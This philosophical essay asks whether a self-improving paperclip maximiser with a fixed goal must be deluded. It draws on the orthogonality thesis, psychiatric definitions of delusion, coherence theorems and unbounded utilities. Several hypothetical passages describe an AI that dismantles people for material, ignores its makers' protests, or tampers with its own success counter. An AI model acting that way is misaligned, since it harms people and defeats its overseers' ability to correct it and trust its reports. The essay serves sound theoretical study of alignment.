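# Must a self-improving AI with a fixed goal be deluded, and can delusion be ruled out?

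## The paperclip maximiser and what it would mean for it to be deluded

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial agent whose only final goal, the only thing it wants for its own sake, is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It may also have instrumental goals, such as getting steel, electricity and money, but only as means to more paperclips. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both used the example in 2003, and it has become the usual illustration of a very capable machine with a goal that people find worthless. Paperclips suit the purpose because hardly anyone feels strongly about them, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

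According to a historical note in the entry *Paperclip maximizer* on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since stated that he had in mind a machine whose makers give it some other goal, but which ends up wanting paperclips anyway. Such a maximiser has not misread its instructions, and may know exactly what its makers hoped for. Many readers instead take the story to be about a careless order, in which someone asks a machine for paperclips and it obeys too well.

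Some writers on AI hold that an AI which keeps improving itself while directing everything towards one objective must be mistaken about itself, the world or the worth of its goal. Others hold that it could know every fact and still want only paperclips. Whether the first group is right depends largely on what "deluded" means and which part of the agent could be mistaken.

### How a maximiser chooses

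The agent's world-model predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Its utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky makes that number proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The millionth paperclip therefore counts for as much as the first, so the agent always prefers more.

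Since the agent is rarely certain what an action will lead to, it works with averages. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. The probabilities come from the world-model and the utilities from the utility function. The agent does whatever has the highest total. Suppose that all paperclips last equally long, so that only their number counts, and that the agent has three options:

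| Action | Prediction of the world-model | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old machine | 1,000 for certain | 1,000 |
| Rebuild the machine | 60% chance of 3,000, otherwise none | 1,800 |
| Improve its own planning software, then rebuild | 80% chance of 5,000, otherwise none | 4,000 |

The agent takes the last option, which is a small case of self-improvement. Self-improvement means that an agent changes its own code, training or design, or builds a successor, to become more capable. The same reasoning applies to goal-seeking systems in general. As Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja (2024) explain in introducing a podcast on the subject, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, such a system will reach its goal more readily if it first makes itself more capable, and it can then do so again. The maximiser improves itself only because greater capability helps it make more paperclips.

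Now suppose the planning software is harder to improve than the agent thinks, and the true chance of success is 10%. The last option is then worth 500 paperclips, and the agent has picked the worst of the three because it got a probability wrong. A utility of 5,000, by contrast, expresses how strongly the agent favours an outcome, and no later observation could show it to be false. In this simple model, an agent could have every probability right and still want nothing but paperclips. Anyone who thinks the maximiser must be deluded has to show either that the model leaves something out or that real minds do not separate probabilities from utilities so neatly.

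They usually mean more than a fixed goal, which is a final goal that stays the same while the agent's knowledge and abilities change. They also mean narrowing, which some of them call contracting, where more and more of an agent's attention, models and resources go to one objective. A fixed goal does not obviously lead to narrowing, at least of knowledge. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a maximiser needs no curiosity of its own to do good science. It only needs to understand, as well as we do, that some research will be useful later.

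### Intelligence and final goals

The view that a maximiser need not be mistaken usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis this name in *The Superintelligent Will*. "Orthogonal" is a geometrical image in which intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, and nearly every point stands for a possible agent.

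Bostrom adds some caveats. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. An agent can have all of these skills and still be unreasonable in a fuller sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he ignores. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and notes only that the man could plan flawlessly. The example also bears on delusion, because the man knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt and need not believe anything false about Tuesdays.

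Bostrom supports the thesis with David Hume's view that belief, even about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn everything without acquiring a new motive from what it learned. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume, and gives three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. Great intelligence might not require the particular beliefs that supposedly motivate by themselves. Or someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

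*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the name "orthogonality thesis" is ambiguous. Some readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make the thesis a claim about how often intelligent agents have one goal or another. Bostrom's statement is only about what is possible. Possibility is what matters here, because anyone who holds that a maximiser *must* be deluded is making a claim about every possible maximiser, which a single exception would refute.

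But the orthogonality thesis alone does not supply the exception. Under the thesis, a highly intelligent agent could have the goal of making paperclips, but such an agent could still have some false beliefs. Someone could therefore fully accept Bostrom's statement and still maintain that every highly intelligent maximiser has a particular false belief that keeps it making paperclips.

### The charge and the reply

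The plainest statement of that position comes from Hiveism, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety forums who draws on Mahayana Buddhism and on personal experience of giving up attachment to goals. Hiveism asks what any given goal is for. The answer is usually another goal, and one expects the chain to end at something wanted for its own sake, but Hiveism claims that every candidate proves empty when examined for long enough. Agents pursue goals anyway, Hiveism argues, because they prefer their own model of the world to the information that reaches them, and they act to make the world fit the model. In this view, that preference comes from ignorance about what the agent and the world are. So an agent that could let go of its goal keeps following it only because it is confused about what the goal is. For Hiveism, the paperclip maximiser is the extreme case, an agent that has blown up an arbitrary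 goal to infinity, and paperclips are worth maximising only from its own point of view.

The first half of this argument has a gap. If nothing outside the goal of making paperclips justifies it, an agent that believed in such a justification would be wrong. But this doesn't show that the maximiser believes in one, and an agent built on the pattern of the table above has no use for that belief. The second half, about the agent's ignorance of its own nature, needs separate treatment. Much of the support for both halves is one person's introspection, which is some evidence about how human goals feel under examination but little evidence about machines.

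Hiveism has since given up part of the claim. In *Why Alignment Is an Attractor, Not a Specification*, an essay that Anthropic's language model Claude composed in conversation with Hiveism, the two agree that understanding does not supply motivation, so an agent can fully understand that its goal is arbitrary and remain unmoved. But they still argue that a truly general intelligence examines its own assumptions and will sooner or later examine its goal. To go on as before, it must then wall the goal off from further scrutiny, which the essay presents as a growing burden on the agent's intelligence. On this view, having a final goal is no longer enough to make an agent deluded, but *keeping* one requires a blind spot. Claude calls the assumption that an agent could not keep its goal sealed off for good "a bet, not a proof".

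Opponents reply that there is nothing the maximiser fails to see. The fullest popular version of this reply is *Orthogonality*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. It uses the example of a person who badly needs to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person would not stop making cubes after reflecting that they are boring, unless something else paid as well. Another mind could do all the thinking that goes into producing cubes for money, but with its conclusions leading directly to action. Such a mind could understand human morality better than humans do and get top marks in a written ethics exam, but the results of its moral reasoning would not guide its actions.

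The supplement also answers the objection that an agent like this must be obsessed, since a rich and powerful machine could easily spare a little for other things. It replies that this objection assumes the machine slightly values other things but stubbornly neglects them. The cube-maker gives them no weight at all, so it has no concern for them to suppress.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with two rankings. People rank outcomes as better or worse, while the maximiser ranks them by how many paperclips they contain. The maximiser does not consult the ranking by value when it takes a person apart for raw material, so it is not claiming that the person's life has little value. It is answering a different question from the one people answer, so it does not contradict them and therefore has not got the answer wrong.

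The cube example shows that the planning is possible. It doesn't show that a mind able to reflect on itself could want cubes for their own sake, because the person who sells cubes has a further, ordinary human reason to make them. Yudkowsky sees the difficulty. He can point to mathematical formulas for idealised agents, with unlimited computing power, that pursue any goal written into them. But he concedes that the simplest of these agents cannot modify themselves, and that if they were the only examples, self-reflection might still turn out to make a difference. He also says the strong form of his thesis would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect in its self-understanding kept it from noticing how pointless they are. That is very nearly what Hiveism and Claude suspect. The two camps therefore disagree about whether an agent needs such a defect to keep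 a fixed goal.

### What counts as a delusion

The most detailed account of delusion comes from psychiatry. Standard examples are a man who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife (Capgras delusion) and a woman who believes that she is dead (Cotard delusion). The glossary of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual of 2013, defines a delusion as a false belief, based on a wrong inference about external reality, that a person firmly holds despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. Beliefs that are normal in the person's own culture do not count, and a false belief involving a value judgement counts only when the judgement is "so extreme as to defy credibility". Elsewhere the manual defines delusions more briefly as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", which does not require the beliefs to be false.

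Philosophers and psychologists have objected to nearly every clause of the long version of the definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on delusion both describe. Some of their objections matter a great deal when the definition is applied to a machine.

A delusion could be true. A man may be convinced, on no evidence and against all argument, that his wife is unfaithful, and she may happen to be. His belief is a delusion because of the way he holds it. It is still better here to keep falsity in the definition, because the maximiser is accused of getting something wrong. But a maximiser that was right by luck would have the same fault in its workings, and might be wrong next time.

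The definition of delusion can't be limited to beliefs about *external* reality. The psychologist Max Coltheart cited patients who say that they have no bodily organs, or that other people put thoughts into their minds. These beliefs are about the patients themselves, yet they are delusions by any ordinary standard. Several of the arguments against the maximiser also depend on what it believes about itself. The clause about culture doesn't help either, because a maximiser could make a million copies of itself that all agreed with it without adding any evidence for its beliefs.

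The rider about value judgements does not by itself show that the paperclip maximiser is deluded. A preference for paperclips over all living things does defy credibility, but the rider applies to false *beliefs* that involve a value judgement, so one would first have to identify such a belief. Credibility under the rider also depends on what people find credible, so any sufficiently alien mind would count as deluded, however much it knew.

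In *What Makes a Belief Delusional?*, Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett distinguish the epistemic defining features of delusion, which concern truth, justification and evidence, from the psychological ones, which concern harm, such as disruption to a person's life. The harm test doesn't help with a maximiser, which may function very well by its own standards while ruining everyone else's life. That leaves the epistemic features. With the doubtful clauses removed, the definition is that a delusion is a false belief that an agent keeps even though the evidence available to the agent counts against it.

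An agent can be wrong or seem strange without meeting this definition. An agent that has never had the relevant evidence is ignorant, and one that drops a false belief when the evidence comes in has made an ordinary error. On Hume's view, desires are neither true nor false, so an odd desire, such as a wish for more paperclips, cannot be a false belief.

Obsession is also different from delusion. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) describes obsessions as unwanted, intrusive thoughts that go against a person's values and that the person tries to suppress. It contrasts them with overvalued ideas, which fit the person's values and which the person welcomes and defends. The maximiser does not struggle against its goal, so if it resembles either kind of patient, it is the one with an overvalued idea. The likeness is only partial, because an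 overvalued idea is about how things are, and the maximiser's goal is not.

The old diagnosis of monomania comes closer, and its history includes a version of the present dispute. Early in the nineteenth century, the French physician Jean-Étienne Esquirol described monomania as delirium confined to a single subject in an otherwise sound mind. His teacher Philippe Pinel had already described *manie sans délire*, or madness without delusion. *Moral insanity and psychological disorder* (Jones, 2017) recounts that Pinel thought a patient's understanding could be unimpaired while his impulses drove him to violence, and that in 1835 the English doctor James Cowles Prichard extended the idea to people whose wishes and attachments had changed but who could still reason as well as before. A paperclip maximiser that knows all the facts would fit Pinel's or Prichard's account, since its beliefs are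 sound but, from a human point of view, something has gone wrong with what it wants.

The nineteenth-century article *On Monomania* quotes a Dr Moreau, who held that the intellectual faculties cannot be disordered only in part, and that even the slightest disturbance transforms the whole. Hiveism and Claude similarly suspect that a sealed-off goal damages the rest of the intellect.

Daniel M'Naghten shot the British prime minister's secretary and stood trial for murder in 1843. The prosecution argued that he had an organised mind, since he had planned the attack, paid his rent, worked at his trade and sent out his invoices. Doctors who had interviewed him in prison testified that he was nevertheless deluded. Competence in practical affairs therefore does not rule out delusion, which matters for the paperclip maximiser because it is supposed to be competent at everything.

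Finally, delusion is different from input tampering, in which an agent alters its own observations so that they indicate success, for instance by rewiring the counter on a production line. Technical writers call this self-delusion, but the name is misleading because an agent can tamper with a counter and know that it is doing so.

### Four maximisers

The first case is a maximiser that knows all the facts. It knows how many paperclips there are, how its own code works, where its goal came from, and that people think the goal absurd. It is not deluded by the definition, because it has no false belief to keep. To resist this conclusion, an opponent has to deny that such a maximiser is possible, and there are two main ways to do so. One is to argue that wanting paperclips already involves a belief about them, for instance that they are worth wanting. The other is to argue that the facts include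 one, perhaps about the self, that no agent could take in and still have the goal. Repeating that paperclips do not matter is not enough, because this maximiser can agree that they matter to nobody else and keep making them.

Another maximiser makes paperclips because it believes that they are objectively good, meaning good whether or not anyone wants them. This belief is almost certainly false. If there are objective values, paperclips are unlikely to be the supreme one, and if there are none, as opponents of moral realism hold, the belief is false for that reason. It is harder to say whether the belief is a delusion, because that depends on the agent's evidence. Coltheart and others have noted that some clinical delusions are, in practice, impossible to disprove, and a claim about objective goodness may be as hard to test. The agent is deluded if it has met strong arguments against its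 belief, cannot answer them and believes as firmly as before. If it has met no such arguments, or if nothing could count for or against the claim, it is at most mistaken. The agent's goal depends on the false belief if losing the belief would make it stop making paperclips. If it would carry on, the goal does not depend on the belief, and without the belief the agent would be like the maximiser that knows all the facts.

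A third agent feeds itself a false paperclip count. Whether it is deluded depends on what it wants and what it remembers. If its real goal is a high number on the counter, it may know that the number is fake. It then has no false belief, and strictly speaking it is not a paperclip maximiser. If it wants actual paperclips and has an accurate world-model, it will see no point in tampering, because a counter that reads one billion over an empty warehouse has an expected utility of zero in the table. A true maximiser will therefore tamper only by mistake, because its world-model does not distinguish the counter's reading from the number of paperclips. If it then believes it has a billion paperclips, it is deluded when it disregards contrary evidence it can still access, such as a full stock of unused wire or a record of the rewiring. If it has erased all such evidence, the definition classes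 it as ignorant rather than deluded, which is slightly uncomfortable because it brought the ignorance on itself.

The remaining maximiser counts staples as paperclips. It has made 1,000 objects, 400 of them staples, so it counts 1,000 paperclips when there are only 600. So far this is an ordinary error, which the maximiser would correct if it learned that the 400 objects fire into paper and cannot be slid off again, and revised its count. If it sees all this and keeps explaining it away, it has become deluded about a plain matter of fact, not a philosophical question. However, much of the same behaviour could come from an agent whose goal was always "paperclips or staples" and which has made no mistake. One could test this by correcting the agent and watching what it does. An agent in error would accept the correction and melt down the staples. An agent with the wider goal would agree that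 they are staples and go on making them. A deluded agent would insist that they are paperclips, but a lying agent might do the same if it had something to gain.

### Two questions

These cases raise two questions that writers on the subject tend to confuse. The first is whether every self-improving agent with a fixed goal must be deluded, in the sense of holding some false belief against its evidence. The second is whether the agent itself, or someone watching it, could establish that it has no such belief.

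Whether a paperclip maximiser must be deluded is a question about all possible maximisers. Examples of deluded ones do not help to answer it, since nobody doubts that a maximiser could miscount staples. The answer depends on whether a maximiser that knows all the facts is possible. Whether delusion can be ruled out is a question about knowledge, and it stays open even if such a maximiser is possible. An agent that has explained away the evidence about its staples may find its own beliefs as coherent as an agent with nothing to explain away would. If delusion were necessary, it could never be ruled out, because every maximiser would be deluded. Even if it is avoidable, someone still has to find out which maximisers have avoided it, and a proof that an undeluded one could exist would not help us recognise one.

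## Whether a single fixed goal can be coherent

Critics sometimes call the goal of having as many paperclips as possible incoherent, meaning that it contradicts itself. If it did, a paperclip maximiser that knows all the facts would be impossible. Coherence means consistency among an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices, whatever the preferences are for. Economists and philosophers have a standard set of tests for it.

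### The axioms and the money pump

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The paperclip maximiser meets all four axioms as long as the lotteries have finitely many outcomes.

| Axiom | What it requires | Why the maximiser meets it |
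|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent | It compares expected numbers of paperclips, and two numbers are always equal or unequal |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Numbers cannot run in a circle |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing | A 70% chance of 500 paperclips adds 350 to both sides |
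| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | With prizes of 1,000, 500 and none, a 60% chance of 1,000 is better than a certain 500 and a 40% chance is worse |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if one can represent it as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

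The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts willingly and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent likes paperclips but also prefers green wire to red, blue to green, and red to blue, and would give up a paperclip to have red rather than blue. If it starts with a red spool, a trader can offer it a green spool for the red one, then a blue spool for the green one, and then the red spool back for the blue one and a paperclip. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with the spool it started with and one fewer paperclip.

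| Offer | Spool afterwards | Paperclips afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Red | 100 |
| Green for red, free | Green | 100 |
| Blue for green, free | Blue | 100 |
| Red for blue, at a price of one paperclip | Red | 99 |

The agent has its old spool back and one paperclip fewer. If the agent's preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the round until the paperclips run out. The agent never has a false belief about the wire or the prices. A true maximiser wouldn't make these trades, because the colour of the wire doesn't affect the number of paperclips.

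The axioms put no limit on what the agent prefers. An agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible would satisfy them equally well. They also don't require the agent's probabilities to be accurate. In the parallel argument for beliefs, the Dutch book, an agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. But an agent that is 99% sure a staple is a paperclip and 1% sure it isn't follows those rules, and a bookmaker would need to know more about staples to exploit it. Coherence is therefore a much weaker condition than freedom from delusion.

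### The dispute over what the theorems show

Writers on AI safety have often used these results to predict how advanced AI will behave. They reason that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen, that a very capable agent will avoid doing so, and that it will therefore maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, denied that any theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not concern bad strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that another policy beats, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The remaining arguments, money pumps, rest on assumptions that a critic can reject.

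Thornley mainly argues against completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. Often it wouldn't, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A trader might try to exploit this by offering the album for the egg and a dollar, then the egg alone for the album. But the person's preferences don't require them to make both swaps, and they can avoid losing the dollar by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would keep the album rather than accept the egg alone.

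Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one. Such an agent passes over an option only when some later outcome is no worse, so it always has an acceptable option left.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader said that the title was wrong and that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. Others objected to the definition of "coherence theorem", arguing that a theorem that derives expected utility from four plausible conditions is a result about coherence. Thornley answered that the important question is whether sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy the axioms. That seems right, and no choice of definition can answer that question.

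Neither side's argument implies that the paperclip maximiser is incoherent, because it scores every outcome with a single number and so can compare any two. The dispute matters more for whether a mind with several goals will narrow to one. If Thornley is right, an agent that cannot weigh its goals against each other can avoid exploitation without merging them, so coherence alone does not push a mind towards a single goal.

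It is also hard to say what counts as an outcome. The agent with the coloured spools looks foolish only if it cares about what it ends up holding. If it enjoys swapping, it got what it wanted. When outcomes are whole histories described in enough detail, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists essays on both sides of the resulting debate. Rohin Shah argues that coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behaviour, while Katja Grace argues that they still imply a force towards it. The problem does not arise for the maximiser, because the example specifies what that agent cares about.

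### Coherent eccentrics

Many philosophers think an agent could be perfectly consistent and still want something that no reasonable agent would want. The standard case is Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit rules out every mistake that might explain this. The man knows that he himself will feel the pain and that the days of the week are a convention. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Parfit calls the indifference "a bare fact".

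Parfit thinks the preference is irrational because the day on which a pain falls doesn't affect how bad it is. He uses the case against subjectivism about reasons, the view that what someone has reason to do depends in the end on what they want, or would want if they were informed and consistent. The man is informed and, Parfit supposes, consistent, so a subjectivist has to say that on Monday he has no reason to spare himself agony the next day. Parfit finds this incredible and rejects subjectivism.

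The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a tyrant who aims to make other people suffer and whose beliefs, plans and preferences all fit together. Anyone who calls him irrational has to appeal to something other than coherence.

Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) accepts the conclusion that Parfit finds incredible. Street holds that reasons exist only from the standpoint of a creature that already values something. If the creature has its facts right and its values are consistent, it has no further standard to violate. She suggests that we resist this because we picture the eccentrics as ordinary people with one odd trait, who would indeed be confused or in conflict with themselves. A fully coherent being with that trait would be very unlike anyone we have met, and she thinks that once we imagine it in detail, our sense that it is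 making a mistake fades.

Parfit's man doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts, Street points out that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves effectively work against each other. He is then open to a money pump. On Monday he pays a dollar to move a mild operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, when it will be agonising. On Tuesday morning he cares about pain again and pays another dollar to move it back. This version of the man is therefore not coherent. If the pain doesn't bother him on Tuesday either, his earlier indifference looks sensible. The difficult case for Street is a man who suffers on Tuesday as anyone would but still stands by his choice while suffering.

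The paperclip maximiser's goal stays the same every day, so it can't be exploited by a money pump. Its goal is more like Caligula's, which is strange as a whole but contains no strange exception. Parfit's example is also less persuasive for the maximiser. We find the example convincing because we know what agony is like and cannot believe that anyone lacks a reason to avoid it, but a maximiser that feels nothing has no agony to ignore.

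Even if Parfit is right, it doesn't follow that the maximiser is deluded. Parfit stipulates that the man has no relevant false belief, and still calls him irrational. To conclude that the maximiser is deluded, one would also have to assume that wanting something involves believing there is reason to want it.

### The trouble with an unlimited count

The maximiser does fail the tests of consistency when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the basic problem in 1713, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* works through the modern form. Put in terms of paperclips, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the agent gets 2ⁿ paperclips. The expected number is

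½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite total. An agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips would give up any finite stock of them for one play, even though it has a three-in-four chance of winning four paperclips or fewer. If it plays and wins 1,024, it will hand them all back for another turn, and it would do the same with any other number it could win. It also breaks the continuity axiom. However small the chance of a play, the agent prefers that chance to one certain paperclip, so no gamble between the game and nothing is ever bad enough.

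The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson observed that the paradox spreads to other choices, even if the agent is almost certain that nobody could pay out such prizes. If the agent gives the offer even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being genuine, the expected value is still infinite. Every action with some chance of leading to the game then has the same infinite value, so the agent can no longer choose between running its old machine and rebuilding it.

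Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) derives a contradiction. In a paperclip version of the argument, the first prize is one paperclip and each later prize is three times as large as the one before. The agent may trade any prize for a 50% chance of the next one and a 50% chance of nothing.

| Prize | Probability | Exchange for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | A half chance of 1 |
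| 1 | 1/4 | A half chance of 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | A half chance of 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | A half chance of 27 |
| … | … | … |

Every exchange is an improvement, since half of 3 is more than 1, half of 9 is more than 3, and so on. After all the exchanges, the agent has a 1/4 chance of one paperclip (half of 1/2), a 1/8 chance of three, a 1/16 chance of nine, and so on, with a 1/2 chance of nothing. That is the gamble it started with, so the agent prefers the gamble to itself. The argument assumes that a gamble gets better if every one of its infinitely many branches gets better. Several people in the discussion of Christiano's post rejected this assumption. Christiano replies that the alternatives are also bad. For instance, someone who treats all infinitely good prospects as incomparable will not care about receiving an extra dollar in every possible world.

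In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) showed that an agent that takes every computable world seriously cannot make the sum converge by giving the enormous prizes very low probabilities. A computable world is one whose behaviour some computer program could generate. De Blanc's agent gives every such world that fits its observations a probability no lower than some positive limit that a program could calculate. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any action it has not yet tried fails to converge.

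This is because short programs can produce gigantic numbers. Let B(*n*) be the largest output of any of the first *n* programs. De Blanc proved that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Since the limit on the probabilities is computable, infinitely many worlds have a utility of at least one divided by their probability. Each of these worlds contributes a term of size at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

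*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* sketches an example of this imbalance. Adding a number *m* to a program that contains all past observations takes roughly log *m* extra bits, so the program's probability is a constant divided by *m*. If the world it describes has *m*² paperclips, its contribution to the sum is that constant times *m*. Larger numbers therefore contribute more to the sum, even though their worlds are less probable.

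De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to whole policies of an agent that keeps interacting with its surroundings. If utility is a count that can't go below zero, every policy has infinite expected utility. The proof assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, which de Blanc compares to supposing that people care about perceiving their families rather than about the families themselves. A true paperclip maximiser cares about paperclips, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, and de Blanc leaves open how far the argument extends. But the sketch with *m*² paperclips counts objects in the world, so caring about paperclips rather than perceptions probably doesn't avoid the problem.

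### What a ceiling would cost

De Blanc considers several remedies, among them ruling out some of the computable worlds. The simplest, he suggests, may be a bounded utility function, meaning one that never passes some ceiling. Suppose the utility of *n* paperclips is 1 − 1/*n*, for one paperclip or more. The coin game is then worth

½(1 − ½) + ¼(1 − ¼) + ⅛(1 − ⅛) + … = 1 − ⅓ = ⅔,

which is the utility of three paperclips. So the agent would trade three paperclips for a play, and no more.

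Utility must have a ceiling to keep the value of every such game finite, since slower growth as the count rises is not enough. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed using the square root of the prize, which gives the original game a finite value. But two centuries later the mathematician Karl Menger noticed that larger prizes can offset this. If the game pays 4ⁿ paperclips, their square root is 2ⁿ and the sum is infinite again.

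The drawback is that the agent now wants something different. If it must choose between 1,000 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of a million and a 0.1% chance of one, it takes the certain thousand, which has a utility of 0.999, slightly more than the gamble's. Yudkowsky's maximiser, for which the millionth paperclip counts as much as the first, would take the gamble. An agent that began with the unlimited goal would be changing its final goal if it adopted the bounded one, not merely correcting it. In the discussion of Christiano's post, someone quotes the maxim "The utility function is not up for grabs." Even with the ceiling, the agent still prefers more paperclips to fewer, and it will go on using spare material to become slightly more certain of having them.

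A ceiling is also not quite enough to guarantee a best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment, from maximising a reward signal to maximising general utility functions. In one example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and it gets 1 − 1/*t* if it does so at step *t*. The reward never passes 1, but there is no best plan, because waiting one more step is always better and an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. A maximiser that could always improve itself once more before starting production would have the same problem.

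Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity here is different from the axiom of the same name, and means roughly that events in the far future make less and less difference to the total. An idealised agent with such a utility function can pursue one goal forever without contradiction. The formal problem therefore comes from the lack of a limit, not from having only one goal, and an agent that wanted unlimited human happiness would have the same problem as one that wanted unlimited paperclips. The problem is a defect in how the agent ranks gambles rather than a false belief, and the agent could be fully aware of it.

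### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore makes a charge of incoherence that does concern beliefs. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014) discusses a machine that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its makers protest that they didn't mean this and that its reasoning must have gone wrong. In the usual story the machine carries on anyway. Loosemore thinks it could do so only under what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, by which the machine, once it has reached a conclusion, cannot consider that its reasoning may have failed.

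But a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail because many of its concepts are vague, new information can overturn old, its probabilities contain errors, and it had to cut some of its searches short. Loosemore concludes that it would act as if it were infallible while knowing that it isn't. He expects the machine to notice this contradiction and redesign itself.

Loosemore has in mind a class of designs he calls Canonical Logical AI, which reason with explicit statements about the world and store their goals as statements of the same kind. He contrasts them with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In such a system, no single statement fixes the goal, and context can always count against a strange conclusion. He says human brains, the only working examples of general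 intelligence, are of this second kind. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that real developers put sanity checks into their systems all the time.

Rob Bensinger had already replied to an earlier statement of the argument, in which Loosemore wrote that a machine too confused to tell pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused to become powerful. Bensinger grants that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant better than they do, but argues that it would not act on that understanding unless its goal already required it to. Adding the instruction "do what we mean" doesn't fix this, because programmers have to write it into an early version of the system, before it is clever enough to work out what they mean by it. If they get it slightly wrong, the later and cleverer versions will understand the error but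 still judge their plans by the faulty criterion.

Who is right depends on the machine's actual goal, which the story of the drip leaves unclear. If the goal is to bring about whatever its makers meant by happiness, their protest is excellent evidence that the machine has misread them. If it dismisses the protest, it keeps a false belief against the evidence, so it is deluded by the definition used here. Loosemore's argument succeeds against this design and against any machine that cannot reconsider a factual conclusion, such as one that keeps counting staples as paperclips whatever anyone shows it.

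Suppose the AI's only goal is that there be more paperclips. If its makers truthfully say they never wanted this, it can believe them and carry on, because what they wanted has no bearing on how to get more paperclips. It can also take its own fallibility seriously. It might recount its stock, ask for a second opinion, or test a plan on one factory before carrying it out worldwide. This is ordinary expected-utility reasoning, since errors would mean fewer paperclips. For the same reason, it would be willing to redesign itself to be less sure of its conclusions. But its utility function is not a conclusion it reached, so admitting that it makes mistakes gives it no motive to stop wanting paperclips.

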